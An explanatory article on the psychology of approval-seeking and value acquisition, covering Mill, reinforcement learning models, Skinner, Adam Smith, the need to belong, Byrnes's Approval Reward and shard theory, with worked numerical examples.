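# How people learn to want approval and acquire values

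## What it means to learn to want something

A newborn baby wants milk, warmth and relief from pain. Adults want these too, but they also want money, praise, a good name, an honest life or the survival of a family tradition, and some will give up food, comfort or safety for such things. Psychologists, and to a lesser extent philosophers, economists and neuroscientists, study how people come to want these other things. Much of the research concerns approval: whether people are born wanting others to think well of them, or learn to want it because approval brings other good things. The rest concerns values, the things a person treats as worth pursuing or upholding across situations, such as honesty, achievement or tradition.

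### Means that turn into ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill used money to illustrate how people learn to want something. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles and is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want it for itself. Their desire to own it can become stronger than their desire to use it, and can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill attributed this change to association, because money accompanies the satisfaction of so many other wishes that people come to enjoy having the money itself.

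A person wants an end for its own sake and a means only because it leads to something else. If a means can become an end, as Mill held, then people can keep pursuing a goal after it stops serving its original purpose. For example, someone who saved for decades to be safe in old age may still be unable to bear spending at ninety, with ample funds and nobody to leave them to. That person has a learned proxy goal, which is a goal that people adopt because it leads to something they value and still pursue when it no longer does. An observer usually cannot spot such a goal, because money continues to buy things, and a person who wants it as a means behaves much like a person who wants it as an end.

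Mill extended the account to power, fame and virtue. Money has no appeal of its own at first, but power and fame seemed to him to bring some immediate pleasure that at least looks natural. He thought most of the strength of the desire for them still came from association. On this view, the wish for a good name has two sources, one possibly inborn and the other learned.

Mill used this account to argue that people desire nothing except happiness, and philosophers have objected. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore said this thesis was in "naked and glaring contradiction" with Mill's admission that people want money for itself. Mill's defence was that such people want money as a part of their happiness. Even if that defence fails, the claim that people acquire new ends can still be true, because it doesn't require every end to be a part of happiness.

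Money is a weaker example than Mill supposed, though. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, compared two accounts of its appeal. On the tool account, people want money only for what they can get with it. On the drug account, money also acts on them directly, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing nourishment. The two accounts should predict different reactions to a collapsing currency. People quickly abandon a worthless currency, as the tool account implies, but Lea and Webley also pointed to anecdotes of people who keep old notes, and to "money illusion", in which people respond to the figure on a wage or price and neglect what the sum will buy. In a commentary printed with the article, Romanowich, Fantino and Stolarz-Fantino reproduced a photograph of a German woman in 1923 using banknotes as kindling, and argued that tokens that no longer lead to anything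 stay attractive only briefly. Ross and Spurrett, in another commentary, added that people who hoard money purely to have it are extremely rare. Lea and Webley had observed that people in high-inflation countries lose interest in the local currency but stay keen on dollars. This might mean that money as such keeps its appeal, but the tool account explains it equally well, because dollars still buy things.

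Someone who keeps pursuing a goal after it stops bringing rewards may not want it for its own sake. They may not know that the rewards have stopped, or they may be acting from habit. Mill treated habit separately, noting that people can continue to will out of habit what they no longer desire. Psychologists try to tell these cases apart with a devaluation test, in which they spoil the original reward and check whether the learned goal persists.

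The difference between means and ends may also be a matter of degree. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (2018), Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues propose that an activity can fuse with its goal to varying degrees. They name four conditions that favour fusion: repeated pairing, a unique connection between the activity and the goal, perceived similarity, and little delay. The uniqueness condition implies that money should fuse weakly with any one goal, since it leads to almost everything. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had guessed the opposite, that money is so attractive because it is paired with many kinds of reward. Rigoli reports in *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) that experiments have given Skinner's guess modest support at best.

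### Rewards, forecasts and plans

Reinforcement learning provides more exact terms. The name refers both to learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them and to a family of algorithms that do this. These models separate what a learner wants from what it believes. The reward function represents wants by assigning positive numbers to good outcomes, negative numbers to bad ones, and zero to neutral ones. Beliefs are about what leads to what. In Rigoli's example, a person in the kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function assigns 10 to the chocolate and 0 to the fridge. Opening the fridge therefore has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, all of which comes from the chocolate.

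The reward of an outcome and the expected value of an action are different quantities. Aronowitz illustrates the difference with noughts and crosses in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. A player is rewarded only at the end of the game, gaining a point for a win or losing one for a defeat. A clever move in the middle scores nothing, but it has a high expected value because it tends to lead to a win.

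*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews two ways a learner can arrive at an expected value. The learner can plan, by working through the possible consequences of an action and adding up what they are worth now, or use a cached value, which is a running estimate stored from past experience. Suppose the chocolate has gone off and the person knows it. A planner changes the chocolate's value from 10 to 0, so opening the fridge is immediately worth nothing. The cached value of opening the fridge stays at 9 until the person has opened it a few times and been disappointed. Caching is slower to adjust, but it avoids the work of planning, which grows very quickly with the number of steps considered, as when a chess player tries to think six moves ahead.

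People appear to use both cached values and planning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave people a task with two stages. Each first-stage choice usually led to its own second stage but occasionally to the other one, and a further choice there could earn a reward. The two strategies can be distinguished when the less likely second stage pays off. A learner that relies only on cached values will tend to repeat the first choice because a reward followed it, while a planner will tend to switch because the other first choice leads to that second stage more often. The participants' choices showed both tendencies, and Dolan and Dayan note that the mix varied widely between individuals.

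Some outcomes have a value in a person's reward function without any learning. These are innate rewards, and the standard example is food when hungry. Rigoli argues that innate rewards extend beyond bodily needs, because very young children in every culture studied seek bonding and shared attention with adults. Wanting closeness is not quite the same as wanting approval, and theories of approval disagree about whether approval is also innately rewarding. An acquired reward is an outcome that was neutral at first and that a person learned to want for itself.

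Standard models have trouble explaining that second category because they typically keep the reward function fixed. A child in such a model could learn that praise leads to treats but could never come to want praise for itself. Rigoli proposes that the missing step is conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral stimulus that has been repeatedly paired with a reward can itself strengthen behaviour. In this account, the stimulus first acquires a cached value, which then enters the reward function when the person makes later decisions. An obvious objection is that a cached value is by definition a forecast of reward, so it cannot also be a reward. Rigoli replies that anyone who thinks learning can change the reward function has to accept something like this. The reply is fair, but it does not settle whether the stimulus has become rewarding in itself, which devaluation tests would have to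 show.

### A worked example

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for how a stimulus gains value in 1972. In the simple form that Rigoli gives, it reads:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the current value of the stimulus, R(t) is the reward that follows it this time, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the learner expected. If the reward is exactly as large as expected, the value stays the same. Dolan and Dayan cite much evidence that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons track an error of this general kind.

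Suppose a parent says "well done" and then gives the child a treat worth 1. The words mean nothing to the child at first, so V starts at 0, and α = 0.2. After ten pairings, the parent stops giving treats but keeps saying "well done".

| Occasion | Treat, R | Prediction error | Value of praise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
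| 11 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.57 |
| 13 | 0 | −0.57 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

Each treat raises the value by a fifth of its remaining distance from 1, so early pairings raise it most. Each time the treat is missing, the value falls by a fifth, so about half of it is gone after three omissions. Psychologists call this decline extinction. If the parent gave a treat on a random half of the occasions, the value would hover around 0.5, which fits the finding that stimuli gain more value when reward is more likely.

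The number 0.89 measures how strongly praise has become linked with treats, but we can't tell from it whether the child wants praise for itself or as a sign of treats to come. Rigoli points out that most models of conditioning don't clearly distinguish the two, and that researchers have rarely applied such models to conditioned reinforcement.

Recent work has also cast doubt on the rule as a description of how people learn from reward. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In the main task, people had to discover which of three responses was correct for each of several stimuli. A learner driven by prediction errors should become less likely to repeat a response each time it proves wrong. But when there were six stimuli, people mostly failed to avoid their past errors. A model that combined short-term memory with a habit process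 fitted the data better. The habit process strengthens whatever response a person makes, right or wrong.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options for points. The best simple reward-learning model predicted 60.6 per cent of the choices of people it was not trained on, compared with 68.3 per cent for a flexible neural network and 25 per cent for guessing. In a similar four-option task, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) found that the latest reward replaced the old value of the chosen option, which is equivalent to setting α to 1. These results weaken the rule as an account of how people choose. But the participants already had reason to want the points, so the results leave fairly open how well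 the rule describes a child coming to want something new over months.

### Why learned values ought to fade

Taken literally, the worked example makes lasting values hard to explain. If the child hears "well done" once a day with no treat, the value of praise drops below 0.01 in three weeks. Yet Rigoli cites extensive evidence that people acquire their ethical values early in life and largely keep them as adults. Many people stay honest, devout or thrifty for decades after the treats and scoldings of childhood end.

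A lower learning rate does not help much. With α = 0.0002, an acquired value would take nine and a half years of daily disappointment to fall by half, but the child would first have needed nine and a half years of daily treats for the value to get halfway to 1.

There are better explanations. The support may never stop, because an honest adult keeps receiving trust and thanks, so R stays above zero. The value may go untested, since the rule changes it only when the stimulus occurs. Or praise may have some innate worth. If that worth is 0.3, the value of praise falls when the treats end but levels off near 0.3. This is one reason the dispute about whether the desire for approval is inborn matters for the rest of the subject.

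Rigoli's proposal suggests that the learned value of praise might itself count as reward on later occasions. R would then equal V, the prediction error would be zero, and the value would never fall. This cannot be a full explanation, because acquired rewards do lose their value in experiments when the innate reward is absent for long enough. The loss may be less complete than it looks, since a conditioned response that has disappeared in one place can return in another, or return by itself after a while. Rigoli stresses, though, that nobody has yet established whether acquired rewards behave in the same way.

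It is also hard to explain how people learn to value honesty and tradition, because neither is a sight or sound that a parent can pair with a treat. Rigoli offers a speculative explanation, which no experiment has tested. A person who has learned to like attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to parents may infer that all three are ways of "respecting tradition", and pursue that from then on.

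Aronowitz looks for lasting values in how people divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that separating meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and never "spicy or mild?". The old value survives in this habit and still affects what she eats. If Aronowitz is right, a list of what a person finds rewarding would leave out part of what that person values.

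### Three questions that often get mixed up

Researchers have to address three separate questions: why approval matters to people at all, how a person acquires particular values, and why people differ in the values they hold. People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

If every child in a town learned honesty from parental praise, and all parents praised equally, learning would explain how each child became honest but not why some became more honest than others. Those differences would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from genes that make some children respond more strongly to praise. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences, so a twin study in that town could find that honesty was highly heritable even though every child had to learn it. High heritability would therefore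 not show that honesty is inborn. Similarly, proof that the wish for approval is innate would not show where any particular value came from, because children with the same inborn wish could learn gentleness in one society and ferocity in another.

In another commentary on Lea and Webley, Sanabria distinguished the mechanism that makes people seek money from the evolutionary reason it exists. The same distinction applies to approval, which may have helped human ancestors survive whether their children were born wanting it or learned to want it very quickly.

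No single kind of study can settle all of this. Conditioning experiments, many of them with rats, can show that a neutral thing can become an acquired reward, but not that human values usually form that way. Experiments with young children can date the first signs of concern about approval, but an early date alone does not show that the concern is inborn, since smiling adults have already fed a six-month-old baby hundreds of times. Researchers can identify causes by varying praise or payment and observing what children do next, though usually over a short stretch of childhood. Studies that follow families cover longer periods, but parents pass on genes as well as lessons, which makes the effects of upbringing hard to isolate.

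Comparisons of twins and of societies measure differences between people and explain little about how any one person came to care about anything. Brain imaging can show whether praise and money engage the same regions, but not whether praise did so from birth. A simulated learner can demonstrate that a mechanism is sufficient to produce some pattern of behaviour, but this doesn't show that people use it.

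It may be impossible to find out how a particular person came to want something. Rigoli gives the example of John, who wants to start playing basketball. People may have praised John for playing in the past, he may have adopted the goal from his friends, who all want to play, or the desire may have arisen in some way that nobody has studied yet.

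## Theories of why people want approval

Praise may explain why John, in Rigoli's example, wants to play basketball, but only if he already cares about praise. Theorists disagree about where that concern comes from. Some hold that people learn to value approval because it comes with food, comfort and privileges. Others hold that people are born wanting approval, or born wanting lasting relationships, which approval helps them keep. It is also possible that people never want approval for its own sake, and seek it only for what they can learn from it or for the benefits of a good reputation.

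### Learning to like praise

In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull and his followers explained motivation by drive reduction. A bodily need such as hunger produces a state of tension, or drive, and in Hull's theory an event strengthens behaviour only if it reduces a drive. A smile does not reduce a baby's hunger as milk does, but parents usually smile and talk to a baby while feeding it, so after many meals the smile becomes rewarding too. Hull's followers called an acquired reward of this kind a secondary reinforcer. They explained a child's love for its mother in the same way, as a product of feeding. Harry Harlow's experiments were strong evidence against that explanation, because his infant monkeys clung to a cloth model of a mother even when a wire model supplied the milk. A learning theorist can reply that soft contact is itself an innate reward, and that smiles accompany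 cuddles as well as meals.

Skinner agreed that approval gains its value through pairing but rejected drive reduction, because a reward can strengthen behaviour before it relieves any need. He argued that people's attention becomes rewarding to a child because it comes before most of the good things they provide. But attentive people reward only the behaviour they like, so a sign that they are pleased predicts a reward better than attention alone does. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner described this sign as "little more than a nod or a smile" from someone who usually supplies a variety of rewards.

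Skinner called attention, approval, affection and money generalised reinforcers, because each has accompanied several kinds of innate reward. He expected this to make them unusually effective. A stimulus that has accompanied only food should matter little to someone who has just eaten, whereas one that has accompanied food, warmth and play should matter whenever the person wants any of the three. If each need is active a third of the time, independently of the others, the food stimulus has some effect a third of the time and the general stimulus has some effect 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent, of the time. This would explain why praise works at almost any time, but not why it should ever work more strongly than a food stimulus does on a hungry child.

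Few experiments have tested the idea. Sixty years after Skinner proposed it, DeFulio and colleagues (2014) called the evidence for generalised reinforcement "surprisingly scant". Rigoli suggests that the number of settings matters more than the number of rewards. If so, praise should gain most value for a child when it leads to rewards at home, at school and at a friend's house, but nobody has tested this systematically either. The lack of evidence weakens Skinner's explanation of why approval is so powerful. It weakens the claim that people learn to want approval less, because pairing approval with a single reward might be enough to make people want it.

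Skinner also argued that approval could not be an innate reward. He thought that attention, affection and approval had existed in human society too briefly for evolution to produce a need for them. He also thought their signs vary too much from group to group for a response to them to be inherited. He added that the love of money can look just as self-sustaining, though hardly anyone thinks people inherit it. This comparison is a good reason not to infer that a desire is inborn just because it persists. The argument about time is much weaker, because human ancestors depended on one another for food, defence and childcare long before anyone used money. People could also have inherited a response to a few common signs, such as a smile, and learned the local ones as children.

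If approval is an acquired reward, its value should depend on which other rewards have come with it. Praise should matter most from people who control many other rewards, and it should gradually lose its appeal once it stops leading to anything. A child whose carers fed and comforted it without ever seeming pleased should grow up caring little about anyone's approval. Babies who sought approval before they could have learned its value would count against the theory, but such cases are hard to find because babies are fed and smiled at from the first days of life. *Wanting to matter and learning to care* (Dahl, Armstrong-Carter and van den Bos, 2024) cites an experiment in which newborns changed how fast they sucked on a dummy in order to hear a recording of their mother's voice. This is very early for a reward learned through feeding, but babies hear their mothers before birth, and hearing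 a voice is not the same as receiving approval. The experiment is therefore better evidence of an early social reward than of an early wish for approval.

### An inborn desire to please

Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, revised 1790) that nature gave people "an original desire to please, and an original aversion to offend". He called the desire "original" because he thought it did not derive from any other. He thought nature made people find approval agreeable "for its own sake", and disapproval painful, because they have to live together. In reinforcement learning terms, Smith treated approval as an innate reward.

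Adam Smith did not think the desire for approval could explain moral behaviour by itself, because someone who wanted only approval would pretend to be good and hide their vices. He proposed a further desire, to be the kind of person who deserves approval, and used examples to distinguish the two. A man who is applauded for something he did not do should take no satisfaction in it. Someone who has acted well can be content even if nobody finds out. A wrongdoer who is certain he will never be discovered still feels shame, because he imagines how an impartial and fully informed spectator would see him.

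These examples imply that undeserved praise should give little pleasure, but Smith knew that people often enjoy it. He mentioned the liar who invents adventures to impress the company and enjoys the admiration. Smith attributed this to vanity and said that only weak and superficial people take much delight in praise they know they don't deserve. This makes his claim hard to refute, since anyone who enjoys undeserved praise can be classed as weak.

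Smith also gave learning a large role. He thought that a person who grew up alone would not think about whether their mind or face was beautiful or ugly, because other people's reactions are the mirror in which we first see both. People learn from experience which conduct others like, and they get into the habit of imagining applause after it. A learning theorist could accept most of this and dispute only Smith's claim that the initial pleasure in approval is inborn.

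Baumeister and Leary (1995) propose a different inborn motive in *The Need to Belong*. People need frequent and mostly pleasant contact with a few others, and need to believe that those others will go on caring about them. Evolution would have favoured children who stayed close to adults and adults who formed lasting attachments. They argue that people are therefore probably born to enjoy contact and to suffer when they lose it, and that these feelings shape what they learn. In this theory, approval matters mainly because people cannot meet their inborn need for relationships without it.

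The theory predicts that people should seek new relationships until they have a certain minimum, after which each further relationship should bring less satisfaction. Relationships should also partly replace one another, so that close family ties make up for some loneliness at work. Someone with a secure family and good friends should therefore care less than a lonely person about impressing a new acquaintance. Baumeister and Leary accept that their hypothesis would be wrong if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation, or felt nothing when their relationships were about to change. A celebrity who craves applause despite having a loving family would suggest that the approval motive has other sources besides the need to belong, but would not refute that need.

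Much of the evidence that Baumeister and Leary review concerns how easily people form attachments. In one classic study, boys whom researchers had randomly assigned to new groups soon became fiercely loyal to them. In another, people favoured members of their own group even when they knew that a lottery had decided who belonged to it. Latané, Eckman and Joy found that participants who received electric shocks together liked each other more than participants who received none, although the effect was statistically significant only among firstborns. Simple pairing implies that suffering together should instead make people dislike each other. The finding does not rule out learning, however, because, as Baumeister and Leary acknowledge, company can reduce distress and this relief might itself be the reward.

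They also acknowledge that people do not befriend everyone they meet, and suggest that people may stop seeking new relationships when they have enough. Unless researchers can independently measure when someone has enough, the theory fits both people who seek company and people who don't.

Leary also developed sociometer theory, which connects the need to belong with self-esteem. On this theory, self-esteem works like a gauge of social acceptance. A snub lowers self-esteem, which feels bad and prompts the person to repair the relationship or find another. Someone who seems to be pursuing self-respect may therefore be responding to a system that evolved to protect their place among other people. The theory implies that being left out of a team by a vote should hurt self-esteem more than being left out by a lottery, because only the vote reveals what others think. Finding people whose self-esteem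 stayed level through repeated rejection would count against the theory.

Smith's contented man, who knows that he acted well and that nobody will ever praise him for it, is harder for sociometer theory to explain. The theory can account for his contentment if the gauge registers how others would react as well as how they do react. But that is close to what Smith said about the imagined spectator, so it is hard to use private pride to decide between the two accounts.

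### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute studies human motivation because it bears on the safety of future AI. He has tried to specify how an inborn desire for approval could work in the brain, and in 2025 he named this motive Approval Reward.

Any inborn mechanism for wanting approval must somehow let the inborn part of the brain recognise situations that only the learned part can understand. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) calls this the symbol grounding problem. Genes can wire a newborn to react to sugar on the tongue, but not to the news that a particular classmate admires them, because a child has to learn who the classmate is and what admiration means.

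In Byrnes's solution, simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and eye contact, and with experience the same response also occurs when a person thinks of someone. The response turns attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. For a fraction of a second, the parts of the brain that represent feelings settle instead on feelings that fit the other person, such as stress if the boss looks stressed. Circuits that have learned from the person's own experience to recognise pleasure and displeasure then signal to the inborn part of the brain that the other person seems pleased or displeased.

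The signal becomes a reward or a punishment depending on who the other person is. A simplified version of the rule is:

reward = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if they seem displeased. The term f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and a is the brief jolt of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Suppose a neighbour and a boss are both mild friends (f = 0.5) and both look delighted (p = 1), but the boss causes more arousal (0.8 against 0.2). The boss's delight is then worth 0.4 and the neighbour's 0.1. If the boss were an enemy (f = −0.5), the same delight would be worth −0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and Byrnes thinks that the change from friend to enemy also alters behaviour in ways that a single scale does not capture.

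The rule that produces sympathy for friends and spite towards enemies also produces a wish for approval. The circuit responds strongly to eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about whoever they are looking at. The feelings that get rewarded are therefore very often other people's feelings about the child, and children learn to want others to be pleased with them in particular. Byrnes first thought that approval matters in proportion to how much one admires the person giving it. He now thinks its value depends on how important that person seems, though the two often go together. He mentions his nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration but barely cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

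Byrnes derives several familiar kinds of behaviour from this one reward:

- Credit-seeking and blame-avoidance arise because people feel pleased with those who help them and displeased with those who harm them. The results include real helpfulness, but also flattery and covering up mistakes.
- Prestige-seeking arises because some people are glad to see a person whatever that person has just done, and such general liking is rewarding too.
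- Norm-following arises because people approve of conduct they think proper. It depends on whose approval matters, so thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore people of forty.
- Pride arises because imagining approval gives a faint version of the same reward. Someone in fashionable jeans can enjoy the thought of how their friends would react, even when alone.

Byrnes would not be surprised if some people turned their attention to such imagined approval 10,000 times a day, though that figure is a guess. The mechanism clearly predicts that a person who is sure of not being caught will still feel some reluctance to break a rule, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing that the spider cannot get out. The effect might be small. If people showed no such reluctance even at first, and behaved well only when someone might find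 out, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

In an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes argued that the desire for admiration is inborn. Children seek admiration early and reliably, people differ widely in how much they care about it, and they generally cannot stop caring even when it makes no practical difference. He later argued from reinforcement learning that people want something either because an innate reward regularly follows it within a second or so, or because they are consciously pursuing it as a means to something else. People who enjoy a compliment are rarely thinking about its long-term benefits, so he concluded that approval must bring an innate reward directly.

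The argument leaves out acquired rewards, which people pursue without any further goal in mind. Byrnes could answer that these fade once they stop bringing other benefits, whereas the wish for approval lasts a lifetime. But approval rarely stops bringing benefits in ordinary life, so an acquired wish for it could also last.

Byrnes supposes that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of neurons, probably in the hypothalamus, that inhibit each other as the groups for hunger and fullness do. To his knowledge, nobody has identified the "friend" and "enemy" groups. He is confident about the detectors but much less so about this circuit, which he describes as speculative and oversimplified at best.

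If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, the theory also has to explain why some people are compassionate but care little for admiration, while others are the reverse. Byrnes answers that the balance depends on what triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts only to strong stimuli, such as eye contact, will mostly notice other people's feelings when they are the object of those feelings, and will become keener on admiration than on helping. He predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to fit this description, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

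Norm enforcement is also hard to explain. Byrnes suggests that people who criticise a liar show their friends that they value honesty, and the friends approve. A reader objected in the comments that this works only where everyone already knows that people punish what they disapprove of. If nobody had ever punished dishonesty, onlookers would learn nothing from seeing a liar punished and the punisher would win no approval, so the practice could never start. Sympathy for victims might lead people to start punishing harmful acts, but people also punish harmless offences such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

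Byrnes replied with a two-step model. In the first step, people quarrel for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. From many such quarrels, everyone learns that anger at a person signals dislike of what that person does. In the second step, Carol wants to impress Doris, who admires honesty. Carol can now get angry with a dishonest acquaintance to show Doris that they are on the same side.

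The reader found this reply plausible, but even if it is right, the main point holds, because the first punishments come from anger and not from Approval Reward. The reply also depends on how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy in the brain, which Byrnes says he has not worked out.

### Approval as a means

People might want approval only as a means to other things, which is how Lea and Webley's tool account explains why people want money. One of those things could be information. A violin student cannot easily judge her own playing, but she can learn from her teacher's praise whether she is improving. Smith believed people are born wanting to please others, but he also thought that praise pleases them largely because it confirms that they deserve it. He observed that people who doubt their own conduct are more anxious for approval than people who are sure of it.

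If people wanted approval only for the information it gives about how well they had done, they would prefer the approval of good judges, lose interest in approval once they had that information, and value accurate criticism about as much as accurate praise. When people enjoy flattery they know is insincere, this counts against the theory, because such flattery gives them no information about their merits.

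Dahl and colleagues describe how researchers build a similar distinction into models of social learning. An informational term changes the learner's belief about which option will be rewarded, while a normative term makes agreeing with the majority pleasant in itself. For example, pupils could copy the class's answer in a quiz because they think it is correct or because they enjoy agreeing. An experimenter can separate these motives by telling a pupil that the others guessed at random. A pupil who was using the class's answer only as information should then ignore it, while one who enjoys agreeing should still lean towards it.

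Another theory is that people want a good reputation because others trust, hire and help those they think well of. This can explain why the wish for approval seems to be universal even if it isn't inborn. Children have similar abilities to learn and live among people whose goodwill is useful, so they may all conclude that approval is worth seeking. Byrnes calls this "convergent learning" and rejects it, partly because people care about approval even when it brings them nothing else. Smith had noted the extreme case of men who gave their lives for a fame they could never enjoy. A defender of the reputation theory could answer that these men were acting on a value that had become fixed through long experience. But then approval would have turned from a means into an acquired reward, as Skinner believed.

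Byrnes also points to high-functioning sociopaths, who in his view seek approval only strategically. They are known for inviting pity, which is a good way to get favours but a poor way to win admiration. Most people seem more reluctant to invite pity, which suggests that they want more from others than favours. He offers this only as possible evidence, and it rests on an impression rather than a comparison of how often different people invite pity.

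Results from adolescents are also open to interpretation. Dahl and colleagues cite a study of girls aged 10 to 13 in which those further into puberty tended to overbid in an auction task, putting reputation ahead of money. Dahl and colleagues take this and other findings to mean that puberty makes feeling valued by others more rewarding. An inborn desire for approval could well strengthen at puberty. But standing among classmates also becomes more useful at that age, and a girl who understood this might reasonably give up some money for it.

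Byrnes argues that evolution had a reason to make approval rewarding in itself instead of leaving people to work out when to pursue a good reputation. People, and children above all, are poor at acting on distant consequences. For example, people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves through carelessness, although they know the dangers. Similarly, a child who enjoyed approval would keep useful allies more reliably than one who had to calculate their value each time. The drawback is that people also seek approval when it does them no good. However, a desire for approval would have served children about as well if they had learned it quickly instead of being born with it.

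The table compares the theories on four points that researchers can observe. Not every theorist addressed all four, so some entries are inferences from the theory. Age of onset distinguishes the theories least, because several of them allow for concern about approval in the first years of life. Satiation and unobserved behaviour distinguish them better.

| Theory | Age of onset | Satiation | Unobserved behaviour | Individual differences |
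|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired reward | After repeated pairing with care | When the needs that praise has served are met | Good conduct persists from past learning, then fades if unrewarded | Depend on what has accompanied praise |
| Original desire to please | Very early | No clear limit | The wish to deserve praise still operates | Vain people enjoy undeserved praise; wise people do not |
| Need to belong | Early for closeness, later for approval | When a person has enough secure relationships | Matters if discovery would threaten a relationship | Strongest in people who lack close ties |
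| Approval Reward | Early | People may get used to their usual level of approval | Imagined approval still has a weak effect | Depend on arousal and on what triggers it |
| Information | When a child can use others' judgements | When a person knows how well they have done | Private feedback is as good as public praise | Strongest in beginners and people in doubt |
| Reputation | When a child can foresee what others' opinions lead to | When a better name would bring nothing more | No effect if secrecy is certain | Strongest in people who depend on others' goodwill |

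## Theories of how particular values are formed

A child who wants approval still has to learn what to value, because people approve of different things. One family might praise a child for owning up, while another praises a child for a lie that keeps a brother out of trouble. A girl called Nell might break a cup at four and say the dog did it, but at fourteen tell a shopkeeper that he has given her too much change, even though he would never have noticed. By then she has come to value honesty. Theorists have traced changes like this to the rewards a child receives, the child's acceptance of what parents teach, an inborn system for learning rules, reasoning from evidence, and the adoption of other people's goals.

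### Motives that outlast their origins

Suppose Nell's parents thank her when she tells the truth and get angry when she lies. At first she tells the truth only to please them. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that a motive can later become independent of the needs it grew out of. Nell could therefore still want to be honest when she no longer cares what her parents think. Allport was arguing against psychologists such as William McDougall and Sigmund Freud, who thought adult motives came from a few inborn instincts and still drew their energy from them.

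Allport describes a former sailor who may have first come to love the sea while struggling to earn a living. He is now a rich banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Another example is a workman who cannot do a careless job, even when careful work wins no praise and loses him money. Allport also noticed that people often become what they at first pretend to be, like the professional hostess who grows fond of a role she used to find annoying. Nell might likewise start out wanting only to look honest and later become honest.

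Allport also collected experiments, but habit could explain most of them. When Olson put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears, the rats started cleaning them. A month into the experiment, they were still cleaning their ears very often, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. In industrial studies, workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended. The sailor's longing looks more like a real desire, but Allport offered it as an everyday observation, and the sailor may have enjoyed the sea from the start.

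McDougall had already objected to theories of this kind. If practice can turn a means into a motive, he argued, then the skills people practise most should motivate them most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that only unfinished skills motivate. A toddler who is learning to walk walks for the sake of it, and a new driver badly wants to master the car, but the desire fades once the skill is automatic. Art, science, religion and love remain lifelong motives, in his view, because nobody ever perfects them.

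This reply fits part of Nell's case. She feels no urge to tell the truth about what she had for lunch, because she does so automatically, and honesty matters to her mainly when it is difficult. But Allport's account also has the odd consequence that someone who had become so honest that lying never crossed their mind would have a habit of honesty but no motive for it.

Allport described how means become ends but said little about why minds should work this way. Rigoli suggests that it saves planning, because people can pursue something that usually leads to rewards as a goal in itself and ignore the details of each case. If Nell decided case by case whether to lie, she would have to work out each time who knows the truth, who might tell and what she would lose. If she simply wants to be honest, she can skip all that, though she will sometimes tell the truth when a lie would have served her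 better.

### Shard theory

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a more detailed account of how rewards create values. They thought that how people acquire values might hold lessons for building AI systems. According to their shard theory, a value is a set of learned influences on decisions, called a shard, that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. These thoughts then influence later decisions, forming the beginnings of a friendship shard.

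Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. Sugar on the tongue is an innate reward that causes the brain to strengthen the thoughts and movements that came just before it, a step called credit assignment. The baby first learns to grab a juice pouch within reach. Later it learns to move around to find a pouch and, once it has some picture of its surroundings, to think about where a pouch might be. Together, these learned responses form a juice shard, which pushes the baby towards plans that lead to juice. The baby now wants juice pouches, which are things in the world as it understands it, and it need not have any notion of reward.

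When several shards are active together, each raises the chance of the plans it has favoured in the past. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. For example, an adult may have one shard for sweets and another for staying healthy. The health shard may lead the person to take a street without a sweet shop, so that nothing activates the sweets shard.

On this theory, Nell's honesty is at first limited to particular situations. She admits to breaking a cup, her mother hugs her, and her brain strengthens the thought of telling her mother what happened. She may then be truthful with her mother about broken cups but still lie to her teacher about homework. To become honest with teachers and shopkeepers too, she needs either similar rewards in other settings or a thought general enough to come up in all of them.

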